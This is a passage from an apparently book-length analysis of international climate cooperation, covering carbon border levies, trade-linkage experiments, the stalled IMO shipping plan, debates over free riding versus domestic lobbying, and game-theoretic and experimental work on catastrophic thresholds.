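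The EU levy covers goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon price. They began to owe certificates for goods imported in 2026, though the EU scheduled the first certificate sales for 2027. The charge starts small because European producers still receive most of their emissions permits free, and it rises as the EU withdraws the free permits.

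The EU deducts any carbon price that producers have already paid at home from its carbon levy on imports. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the levy applies in full, an exporter from a country with no carbon price owes €150 per tonne of steel. If that country's government charged the same carbon price, it could collect the €150 and the EU would collect nothing. This gives the government a reason to adopt a carbon price, and a stronger one if more importing countries adopt the same levy.

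The incentive is still much weaker than in Nordhaus's club. The levy applies only to a few kinds of goods, and only to those a country sells to Europe, so a producer can sell its cleanest steel there and the rest elsewhere. The EU designed the levy largely to stop leakage, by making foreign and European producers face the same carbon cost. The threat to collect it is therefore believable, for the same reason the CFC trade ban was, but this design also limits the pressure on other governments. Developing countries object even to this limited levy. C2ES's *Climate Trade and Equity* (2026) lists border carbon charges among the climate policies that raise fairness concerns, especially when poorer countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

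### What happens when others retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep this promise. A country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return, and governments know this about each other.

In their model, the effect of linking trade to the public good depends on whether a country saves more by not contributing than it would lose in a trade war with all the other countries. If it saves more, linkage is useless, because every country would accept the trade war. If it would lose more, linkage creates a tipping game with one equilibrium in which everyone contributes and trades freely, and another in which nobody contributes. As in the CFC example, contributing is worthwhile only if more than half of the other countries do so, so countries may well end up in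 the equilibrium where nobody contributes.

They tested this with 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. A player could save 3 by not contributing. In some groups, free trade with the other four players was worth 12 to each player, and in others it was worth only 4. All groups first played five rounds in which contributions did not affect trade. They then held four votes on whether to link the two, each followed by five more rounds. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other.

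The groups also used different voting rules. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote for linkage linked the two issues for everyone, and players could still choose whether to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed three votes when trade was worth 12 and four votes when it was worth 4. If linkage passed, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute, like countries that have ratified a treaty.

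| Value of trade and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 12, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 4, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| 4, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups tried linkage sooner when one player could impose it (the unilateral rule), but it failed more often. With trade worth 4, all 20 groups under this rule tried linkage, and fewer than half coordinated successfully. After a failure under this rule, groups kept failing or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases. Groups that had waited under the multilateral rule often linked successfully later.

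The multilateral rule gave better results than the unilateral rule when trade was worth 4. When trade was worth 12, the two rules did about equally well, because the groups under the multilateral rule took longer to start. Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a majority vote that did not oblige its supporters to contribute, and this did no better than the unilateral rule. The multilateral rule helped because it made players certain that enough of them would contribute.

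These results favour negotiating a trade penalty together, with a minimum participation clause, over having one country announce it. But the experiment probably understates the danger of linking trade to climate. Its players could always rely on free trade if they kept the issues separate, whereas a failed attempt to link them in the real world might start a trade war that outlasted the climate measure. Barrett and Dannenberg also leave open whether trade is worth enough, compared with what countries save by not cutting emissions, for linkage to work for climate change.

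Governments may doubt that a treaty's members will impose a penalty, even one strong enough to work. Nordhaus's club would have to tax imports from countries its members need as suppliers, allies or customers, and a member that exempted one of these countries would weaken the threat to the rest. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy. A government that considers a penalty unfair may resist it even when complying would be cheaper.

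### One industry at a time

Barrett instead proposed dividing the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and industries. A steel agreement, for example, could set a standard for making steel and let members refuse imports that did not meet it, so the penalty would match the obligation. Members would also have their own reason to enforce the standard, because doing so would protect their steelmakers from competitors who had not paid for cleaner production. Harvard's Belfer Center adds, in a summary of this approach, that one industry's agreement can fail without causing the others to fail.

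Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) renewed the argument in *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, after the UN climate conference in Dubai. They think governments drew the wrong lesson from Kyoto when they turned to voluntary commitments instead of correcting the treaty's incentives. They recommend binding agreements for individual sectors. These would link a country's obligations to its access to trade and give rich and poor countries different roles. Annual climate conferences, which need everyone's consent, could then deal with other matters.

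Negotiating by industry loses some of the advantages of a single carbon price, which encourages cuts wherever they are cheapest. It also requires an agreement in each industry that matters, and some are much harder than others. Governments can inspect imported steel or refuse entry to a ship, but they have no similar control over the petrol that drivers burn in another country.

### The shipping plan

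Shipping ought to be one of the easier cases, because ships need access to ports and governments already regulate them through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Ships carry about 80% of world trade by volume and produce nearly 3% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

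In 2025 the IMO's members agreed on a plan called the Net-Zero Framework, which they intended to add to MARPOL, the convention that had worked for tankers. It would have set two sets of limits on the emissions from ships' fuel, one stricter than the other, with both tightening between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded them would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far over it was. The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping, among other things.

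The members still had to adopt the plan formally. In October 2025 a group of countries led by the United States and Saudi Arabia prevented this, and the meeting adjourned after a very close vote. The US administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the plan, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the administration asked the IMO to drop the plan, arguing that it would promote expensive fuels that were not widely available.

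The plan survived the next talks, in April and May. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, describes two blocs of similar size. The EU, Britain, Canada and Australia wanted to keep the carbon price, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to reopen the plan. The United States also counted Liberia and Panama as partners. Both register ships for foreign owners, so their opposition carried more weight than their size suggests.

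In December the members moved towards a weaker plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text replaces the two sets of limits with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, and earn a return. One delegate said that nobody really knew how this would work, and that small island states would be the last to benefit. The next day the members put off the adoption vote for a second time.

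This failure shows the limits of relying on port access alone, but it doesn't show that sectoral agreements are a mistake. A port that turned away an old tanker kept oil off its own coast, whereas a port that turns away a ship with a dirty engine gets only a tiny share of the climate benefit and may pay more for its imports. Clean fuels also cost far more to introduce than separate ballast tanks did. Large oil producers have reasons to oppose the plan even if every other country adopts it, so they were never in an assurance game.

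The US threats also used trade linkage, but to discourage countries from supporting a public good. Nordhaus's club relies on its members having enough economic power to make staying out expensive, and opponents who hold some of that power can use it to penalize countries for joining.

The IMO's members will consider the new, weaker text in April 2027, but it may still not get enough votes. If it does, ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Tonga has objected that the text only delays the main disputes until the next session, and Tuvalu's foreign minister has suggested taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

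## Whether free riding is the real obstacle

Large oil producers opposed the shipping plan for reasons that had little to do with free riding. Some political scientists think climate policy in general faces this kind of opposition, and that economists have put too much weight on free riding.

The free-rider explanation assumes that each state acts like a single person and weighs costs and benefits to the nation as a whole. It also assumes that contributing costs a state more than it gets back, but that each state would rather have every state contribute than none, and would therefore accept an agreement that bound them all. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a treaty that deters free riding may not help much.

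### Do larger countries do more?

In Nordhaus's simplest model, larger countries charge higher carbon prices because they keep more of the benefit. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, turned this into a test. In their model, countries differ only in population. Country *i* has *P*ᵢ people. Each of them gets a benefit *b*(*A*) from the world's total cuts, *A*, and bears a cost *c*(*a*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ is the country's own cuts per person. The government does best for its people when

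*P*ᵢ*b*′(*A*) = *c*′(*a*ᵢ).

The left side is what one more tonne of cuts is worth to the whole country, and the right side is what that tonne costs. A government can reach this point by charging a carbon price equal to the left side. Since *b*′(*A*) is the same everywhere, carbon prices should be proportional to population.

The United States should therefore have a carbon price about 33 times Sweden's and 2.6 times Japan's. In 2020 the average price per tonne, counting untaxed emissions as zero, was about $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67 in Sweden. Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price across 195 countries. They also found none among the countries that have a carbon price, even after allowing for differences such as income, reliance on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

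This is good evidence that something besides national benefit determines carbon prices, since Sweden's own benefit could not justify $67 a tonne. It is weaker evidence that free riding doesn't matter, because many small countries charge nothing, as the theory predicts, and carbon prices leave out subsidies and efficiency standards, which some governments prefer. A government that cared equally about everyone in the world would also ignore its country's size when setting a carbon price, but it would be unlikely to choose one as low as $0.73.

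Schmidt and colleagues suggest other reasons for weak policies, including lobbying, public opposition and fear of losing industry to competitors abroad. The remedy depends on the reason. A levy on the carbon in imports may be enough if governments mainly fear losing industry, but free riding may call for a penalty on countries that stay out of an agreement, such as Nordhaus's tariff.

### Winners and losers at home

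In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) question whether a state acts like a single person. They reasoned that if the free-rider theory were right, governments would match their climate policies to those of other countries and do little without a treaty to limit free riding. After reviewing statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, they concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether such a treaty is in force.

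Their own explanation is conflict within each country between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. Suppose a carbon tax would cost a few coal companies $1 billion a year and save 60 million people $1.2 billion in medical bills by cleaning the air. The country gains $200 million even if no other country acts. But each citizen saves only $20, while each company loses hundreds of millions, so the companies lobby much harder and may well win. They would still oppose the tax if a treaty bound every other country, because they would still lose $1 billion.

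American policy fits this explanation well. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. The costs and benefits to the country as a whole can't have reversed each time, but different groups had influence over each president. In a 2020 survey that Schmidt and colleagues cite, experts from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy, and chose free riding less often than most of the other options.

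But lobbying at home and free riding abroad can occur together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that the world ends up with too little cooperation because fossil fuel producers either pass the costs of a green transition on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. A trade penalty could also work through domestic politics. If steelmakers faced a tariff because their government had no climate policy, they would have a reason to lobby for a climate policy.

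### What free riding predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. They argue that standard models of collective action imply neither that governments match each other's policies nor that governments do nothing without a treaty.

Two earlier examples support this. In the ten-country prisoners' dilemma, a country does best to abstain whatever the others do, so it has no reason to react to their choices. In the example where cutting *q* units costs *q*²/2, each country cuts 1 unit without a treaty, although all would be better off if each cut 10. A researcher studying these countries would find governments acting on their own and ignoring one another, as Aklin and Mildenberger did in the real world, even though free riding was preventing most of the possible gain.

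This removes the evidence against the free-rider theory but adds none for it. Aklin and Mildenberger had already said that this theory and their own often predict the same behaviour. Their main complaint was that scholars had accepted the free-rider theory on thin evidence. *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), their reply to Kennard and Schnakenberg, repeats that complaint.

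Some versions of the free-rider theory predict that a country will do less when others do more, because each further cut in emissions is worth less than the one before. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found the opposite. In about 200 countries between 1990 and 2024, a country tended to pass more climate laws after a year in which others passed many. Among the 40 to 50 countries with data on policy strictness, policies also became stricter together. These correlations account for steady trends within each country, but Melnick doesn't claim that they prove causation.

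Melnick also looked at two American elections. After Trump's victory in 2016, other countries could expect the United States to do less, so under this version of the theory they should have done more. The rate at which they passed climate laws did not change significantly. After Biden's victory in 2020 they should have done less, but a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. The Biden comparison covers more than four years on either side of the election, including a pandemic and an energy crisis. The result held after Melnick adjusted for such events, but the number of laws passed is a poor measure of how much they cut emissions.

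Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. They don't know whether a green economy will be profitable, and when one country invests heavily, others take this as a sign that it expects to profit. In his model, countries are still tempted to free ride, and a country follows the leader only if its optimism outweighs the risk of an expensive failure.

### How early movers draw in the rest

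Learning is one way that action by some countries can make action more attractive to others. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) builds a broader theory on three observations about climate policy. Cutting emissions often brings a country private benefits, such as cleaner air or a new industry. Countries differ widely in how much they gain from cutting emissions and how much it costs them. Early action by some countries also lowers the cost for those that act later.

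These conditions change the ten-country game. Suppose each payment still gives every country 0.3, but the payer also gets a private benefit, which falls in steps of 0.08 from 0.72 for the most willing country to zero for the least willing. The first payment costs the payer 1, and each later payment costs 0.1 less than the one before.

| Country, from most to least willing | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 8th | 10th |
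|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Private benefit plus 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Cost when its turn comes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The first country pays because it gains 0.02 even if nobody follows. Its payment makes it worthwhile for the second to pay, and so on until all ten have paid, without a treaty or penalty. By the time the ninth country decides, the cost has fallen to 0.2, less than the public benefit that country gets from its own payment, so the dilemma no longer exists.

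If the cost had stayed at 1, only the first country would have paid. If each payment had lowered it by 0.05 instead of 0.1, the second country would have faced a cost of 0.95 for a return of 0.94, so the process would have stopped after the first payment. Falling costs also give countries a reason to wait. Each of the first four countries has to pay when its turn comes, because no country less willing than it would pay at that cost. But the fifth could save 0.1 by letting the sixth pay first.

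Wind power followed roughly this path. California, Denmark and Germany spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies between 1970 and 2000, and the cost of wind power fell by 85%. Danish manufacturers supplied the Californian market and then interested their own government in the technology. Later, places not known for green politics, such as Texas, were installing more turbines than the pioneers. Companies in the new industries also lobby for climate policy, so early action can shift the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger describe.

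In Hale's model, more participants can make cooperation easier, whereas Olson expected them to make it harder. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include someone willing to go first, and less likely to have a gap in willingness large enough to stall the process. Hale therefore views the Paris Agreement more favourably than Barrett does. Its voluntary pledges let willing countries start, and renewing them every five years lets governments promise more as costs fall.

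Clean energy has spread quickly so far, but emissions are still rising, and Hale accepts that the process may stall. A government that depends on oil revenue and cares little about the climate may lose more than it gains even if every state cooperates fully, which contradicts the assumption that every state would like a binding agreement. He thinks that if most other countries had switched to clean energy, they might form a club to penalise the few that refused.

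Hale's theory also doesn't apply to every global problem. When one country takes in refugees, it doesn't become cheaper for the next country to do so, and he thinks countries are strongly tempted to free ride on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Ostrom and the local commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had already argued against leaving climate policy to one global treaty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that managed shared fisheries, pastures and water themselves. She later recommended a "polycentric" approach to climate change, in which many bodies act at once and at different scales. A city can improve its transport, farmers can protect their crops from drought, and companies can clean up their supply chains. Much of this work brings enough local benefit to be worth doing anyway, and people who know and trust each other find it easier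 to cooperate on the rest.

Cities may also escape some of the lobbying that blocks national policy. Coal mines and oil fields tend to be concentrated in a few regions, so a large city often has no local fossil fuel industry to oppose its policies. But as Hale points out, Ostrom's approach offers few ways to get unwilling actors to act, and it doesn't explain how one group's success spreads to others.

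Barrett aimed the warning about inshore fishermen at Ostrom's local cases. Ostrom's book begins with a fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where a cooperative used its authority under national legislation to make rules for sharing the fishing grounds.

Barrett's point is a good reason not to expect 200 states to cooperate the way a fishing village does. It is a weaker objection to Ostrom's later proposal, because cities and companies have governments above them that can support their efforts or overrule them. The harder problem for that proposal is that a city that cuts emissions only as far as it benefits locally will still cut less than the world needs, since most of the benefit of further cuts goes to people elsewhere.

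### Telling the accounts apart

Free riding best explains why states underpay for goods that bring them little private benefit and don't get cheaper as others contribute. The smallpox campaign was short of money early on partly for this reason, and probably also because states had no domestic groups to lobby for it. Domestic conflict explains sudden policy reversals, like those of the United States, and why countries with similar interests adopt such different policies. Hale's theory works best for new technologies such as wind and solar power.

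In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave both the Paris Agreement and the WHO. This is a possible test of the theories, which differ on how other countries would respond to a withdrawal.

| Explanation | Expected response of other countries |
|---|---|
| Free riding, if each contribution is worth the same whatever others do | No change |
| Free riding, if further contributions are worth less and less | They do somewhat more |
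| A treaty at its stable size | They stop contributing |
| Conflict at home | It varies with who holds power in each country |
| Learning from others | They do less if they take the withdrawal as a bad sign |
| Falling costs | They continue where action is already cheap, and move more slowly elsewhere |

The other members' decision to stay in the Paris Agreement is weak evidence against free riding as the main obstacle. When Trump first announced a withdrawal in 2017, every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment, and the other members of the G7 and G20 issued statements without the United States. Hale's explanation is that countries had pledged only what they would have done anyway, so they had no reason to stop. Issuing statements and staying in the agreement also require little of a country.

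Budgets and domestic laws would be better evidence. If domestic conflict drives climate policy, policies after 2025 should change mainly when governments change, and countries with powerful fossil fuel industries should retreat furthest. If governments are learning from each other, policies should weaken even in countries where the same party stayed in power and costs kept falling.

Comparing climate with health would help too, because few industries lose from disease surveillance the way coal companies lose from climate policy. If other rich countries can afford to replace the American money at the WHO but don't, industry lobbying is an unlikely explanation and free riding a more plausible one. Researchers would first have to allow for general cuts to aid budgets, which could also explain the shortfall.

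## Cooperation to avoid a catastrophe

A country that cuts its emissions by one tonne less than it promised usually makes the climate only slightly worse, which is why free riding is tempting. The temptation may disappear if there is a threshold, a level of a harmful activity beyond which a catastrophe occurs. When the world is just short of that threshold, a country that breaks its promise brings the catastrophe on itself and everyone else.

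### A known threshold

Suppose ten countries have to cut emissions by 100 units in total to stay below a threshold. Each unit a country cuts costs it 1. If the total falls short, every country loses 20. To keep the example simple, the cuts have no other benefit.

If the other nine countries cut 10 units each, the tenth pays 10 to complete the total, because it would otherwise lose 20. If the others cut nothing, it would have to pay 100 to avoid losing 20, so it does nothing. All ten cutting 10 units is therefore an equilibrium, and so is nobody cutting anything. This is an assurance game, and a treaty that sets each country's share may be enough to solve it. As Barrett (2013) writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

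In Barrett's model, cuts also slow the gradual part of climate change. Country *i* cuts *q*ᵢ units at a cost of *cq*ᵢ²/2, and each unit of the world's total cuts, *Q*, is worth *b* to every country. Its payoff is

*bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2,

minus a loss of *X* if *Q* falls short of the threshold.

One of his examples has 20 countries, a threshold of 600 units, and *b* and *c* both equal to 1. Without the threshold, the countries would do best to cut 20 units each, for a payoff of 200 each. Reaching the threshold takes cuts of 30 units each and lowers the payoff to 150, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by at least 50.

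But each country must also be willing to do its share. Cutting 30 units costs it 450, and the cheapest alternative is to cut 1 unit for 0.5. By dropping out, it saves 449.5 and loses 29 in benefits from slower warming, so it gains 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. If *X* is above 420.5, countries only need to coordinate. If *X* is between 50 and 420.5, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, even though everyone knows the exact threshold.

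### An uncertain threshold

In the ten-country example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 units. To be safe, the countries now have to cut 120 units, or 12 each. This is still worthwhile, because each would give up 12 to avoid losing 20.

But no single unit now determines whether the catastrophe happens. Within the range, each unit cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to each country but costs the country that makes the cut 1. If the other nine countries cut 108 units between them, the tenth saves 12 by cutting nothing instead of 12 units. This raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 30%, which gives it an expected loss of only 6. Every country has the same reason to hold back, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to cut anything, which makes the catastrophe certain.

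The table shows how the incentive shrinks as the range widens. A unit always costs 1.

| Possible thresholds | Safe total | Value of one more unit within the range, to the country that cuts it | Value to all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–105 | 105 | 2 | 20 |
| 90–110 | 110 | 1 | 10 |
| 80–120 | 120 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 50–150 | 150 | 0.2 | 2 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If each country is equally likely to lose 10 or 30 in the catastrophe, the average loss is still 20, so a country that bases its decisions on the average loss behaves as before.

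In his example with 20 countries, Barrett replaces the known threshold of 600 with a range of 590–610. The loss from catastrophe that would justify eliminating the risk rises only from 50 to 55, but he calculates that the loss needed for countries to coordinate on eliminating it rises from 421 to 8,703. The figure of 8,703 appears to be too high. To eliminate the risk, each country would have to cut 30.5 units. The last unit costs the country 30.5, gives it a benefit of 1 from slower warming, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/20. Cutting that unit is therefore worthwhile once the loss, *X*, reaches 29.5 × 20, or 590.

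Barrett's conclusion still holds after the correction, because wider ranges still have a large effect. With a range of 500–700, the same calculation gives 6,800 (Barrett has 11,560), while a loss of 113 would justify eliminating the risk. For any loss between 113 and 6,800, the countries would agree that they should eliminate the risk but would not do it.

These examples also favour cooperation because the range of possible thresholds has a definite end, so some total is completely safe. If the possible thresholds follow a bell curve with no end point, countries can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Barrett finds that they can coordinate on this only when there are few countries, the loss is huge and there is very little uncertainty.

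Climate thresholds are very uncertain. By one well-known estimate, the large polar ice sheets could become unstable at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Any danger level in AI is at least as hard to locate. In 2009 governments named 2°C as the limit for dangerous warming, but naming a limit does not make damage rise sharply at that point. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine set to go off at a fixed concentration would solve the problem by making the threshold certain.

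### The first experiment

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played a threshold game for money in groups of six. Each player received €40. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to each other. Players kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

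Half of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but only a tenth did at 50% and none at 10%, according to *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review of such experiments by Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016). Only the groups facing the highest risk had a clear financial reason to reach the target, so the low success at the smaller risks is not a failure to cooperate. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%.

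Half of those groups still failed, and Barrett thinks this was almost certainly because they could not communicate. He argues that if the players had a treaty, none would gain by leaving it. If one of the six left, the other five could commit to paying €84 in total. The sixth could then do no better than to add the last €36 and keep €4. As a member, it would have kept €20. The outsider therefore pays more than the members do, unlike in the treaties discussed earlier, where outsiders gained from the members' efforts.

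Later experiments support his view of communication. Hurlstone and colleagues describe one by Tavoni and others in which the risk was 50% and some groups could announce non-binding pledges. Pledges raised the share of groups that succeeded from 50% to 70% when players were equally rich, and from 20% to 60% when they were not. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

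Groups that could not communicate have succeeded at different rates across experiments. Half of Milinski's groups reached the target when the risk of catastrophe was 90%. Burton-Chellew and others found that 88% of groups of six equal players reached it when the risk was 70% or 80%. Milinski's success rate is therefore a poor basis for a precise forecast.

### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

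Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost about €15.

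Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They saw each other's proposals and pledges before contributing. In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel on the screen determined it at the end. The loss was €15 in some groups and anywhere from €10 to €20 in others.

| | Both known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
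|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average target proposed | 151.9 | 149.1 | 166.3 | 167.0 |
| Average pledge per player | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| Average total contributed | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who knew it, but contributed about half as much. Most of them broke their pledges, while 98% of those who knew the threshold contributed at least what they had promised. The two groups that knew the threshold and missed it did so because one member in each contributed far less than promised. Coordination can therefore fail when a group needs every member to contribute, even if nearly all of them keep their pledges.

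The players' incentives explain the difference. When the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, an expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer spends €1 and gets back at most €0.20, although the chip is worth up to €2 to the whole group.

The model wrongly predicted that these players would contribute nothing. Many gave exactly their ten cheap chips, which cost them little and helped the others. People were more generous than the theory assumes, but not generous enough to prevent the loss.

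### How narrow the range has to be

Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If all the others do their share, a player does so too as long as

*Q*max − *Q*min ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*),

where *Q*max and *Q*min are the highest and lowest possible thresholds and *c* is now the cost of an expensive chip. With a loss of €15, a chip that costs €1 and a return of €0.05, the widest range that allows cooperation is 15.8 chips.

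| Possible thresholds | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that didn't guarantee they would avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 treatment, every group suffered the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the study probably reused the data from those groups, and only the three treatments in between are new evidence.

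### Pledge and review

Under the Paris Agreement, countries also review each other's pledges. Shortly before governments signed it, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether this kind of review helps, using groups of five and an uncertain threshold. Players proposed a target, made pledges, contributed, and could then revise their contributions. In some groups, players also rated how much they approved of each other's behaviour, either after the pledges, after the first contributions or at the end.

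With or without review, groups proposed targets too low to be safe, pledged less than those targets required and contributed less than they had pledged. Inside Climate News reports that review led to higher targets and pledges but hardly raised contributions. A low target can be deliberate. In the 2012 experiment, many players thought others would find a target below the safe level of 200 chips more credible and would therefore contribute more. Barrett expects states to do the same, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of one of his talks.

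Players in this experiment lost nothing when others disapproved of them. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and others, which Hurlstone and colleagues also describe, a player's reputation could affect their earnings. Rounds of a climate game alternated with rounds in which players could give each other money. Players contributed much more to the climate fund when the others could see what they gave, because generous contributors later received more gifts. Reviews of national pledges may therefore work better if governments can gain or lose something they value besides approval.

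### The millennium bug and drug resistance

Barrett uses the millennium bug as an example of a known threshold with an uncertain loss. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they might have treated the year 2000 as 1900 and failed. Everyone knew when this would happen, but nobody knew how much damage it would do. Governments and companies repaired their systems, and no catastrophe followed. Barrett points out that we cannot know whether the repairs prevented one or the fears were exaggerated.

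The example supports his theory only weakly. The date was certain, but the number of repairs needed to prevent a wider breakdown was not, and his model depends on the second kind of threshold. Most owners also had reason to repair their own computers whatever anyone else did.

Drug resistance is closer to the climate problem. Bacteria that resist an antibiotic have an advantage while people use the drug, but without it they often grow less well than other strains. Resistant strains win out only if use exceeds a critical level. Barrett and Dannenberg count antibiotic use among the problems in which uncertainty about the threshold encourages free riding, along with debris in orbit, where one collision too many could start a chain of further collisions.

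### From students to states

People in the experiments mostly responded to these incentives, but the experiments cannot show that governments face the same ones. The students could lose €15, while a government has to weigh disasters decades away against costs that its voters bear now. The students also had no lobbies to satisfy, and all ten members of a group had the same amount at stake.

Changing these conditions can make cooperation much harder. In the experiment by Burton-Chellew and others, the share of groups that succeeded fell from 88% to 63% when some players were richer than the rest. It fell to 13% when the poorer players also faced the greater risk, as poor countries do with climate change. Jacquet and others varied when successful players would receive part of their money. When players were paid the next day, 70% of groups reached the target, compared with 36% when they had to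 wait seven weeks. When the money went instead to planting trees to benefit future generations, no group succeeded.

Other differences favour states. Unlike the students, diplomats can talk for years, write binding treaties and add penalties. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's first experiment, told IPS that groups that failed might do better if they played again. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players who didn't know the threshold failed even after five practice rounds, and the world may get no practice round for a catastrophe.

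### Whether early warning helps

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Scientists hope to use this slowdown as an early warning, which would narrow the range of possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that narrowing the range modestly may not change behaviour at all. In the ten-country example, if the range narrows from 80–120 to 88–112, each unit cut is worth 0.83 to the country that cuts it but still costs 1. Countries would start to cooperate only once the range was no wider than 20 units.

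A warning can also be false, or never come. Fishing crews may catch as much as ever until a stock collapses, because some fish gather in shoals of the same size no matter how few are left. Even a correct warning arrives when the threshold is already close, so the world has to cut emissions quickly, which costs more. The higher cost further narrows the range that allows cooperation.

The range of uncertainty about the threshold that still allows cooperation widens in proportion to the loss. If each country's loss from the catastrophe in the ten-country example were 200 instead of 20, the countries could coordinate with a range as wide as 200 units. Barrett's statement, reported by Climate Central, that uncertainty would have to fall to nearly zero is therefore too strong as a general rule. Convincing governments that a catastrophe would be far worse than they think could help as much as locating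 the threshold more precisely.

Weitzman, who proposed the voting rule for geoengineering, argued that the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite if the probability of a catastrophe does not fall fast enough as its size grows. Barrett replies that every country would then want to cut emissions as if it were at war, whatever the others did. Barrett's own model rules this out by assuming that a loss twice as large matters only twice as much.

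### Rescue at the last moment

The countries in Barrett's model choose only once, but in reality one generation emits and later ones live with the result. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models a series of generations, each of which at first cares only about itself. Carbon accumulates until the world reaches the brink of a catastrophe.

If all countries reach the brink together, the model predicts that they will avert catastrophe at the last moment. Earlier generations keep emitting because later generations will suffer the worst of the damage. The generation at the brink would suffer it themselves, so they stop further warming, even without a treaty. Doing so greatly lowers living standards for them and everyone after them, and the climate they live in may already be very unpleasant.

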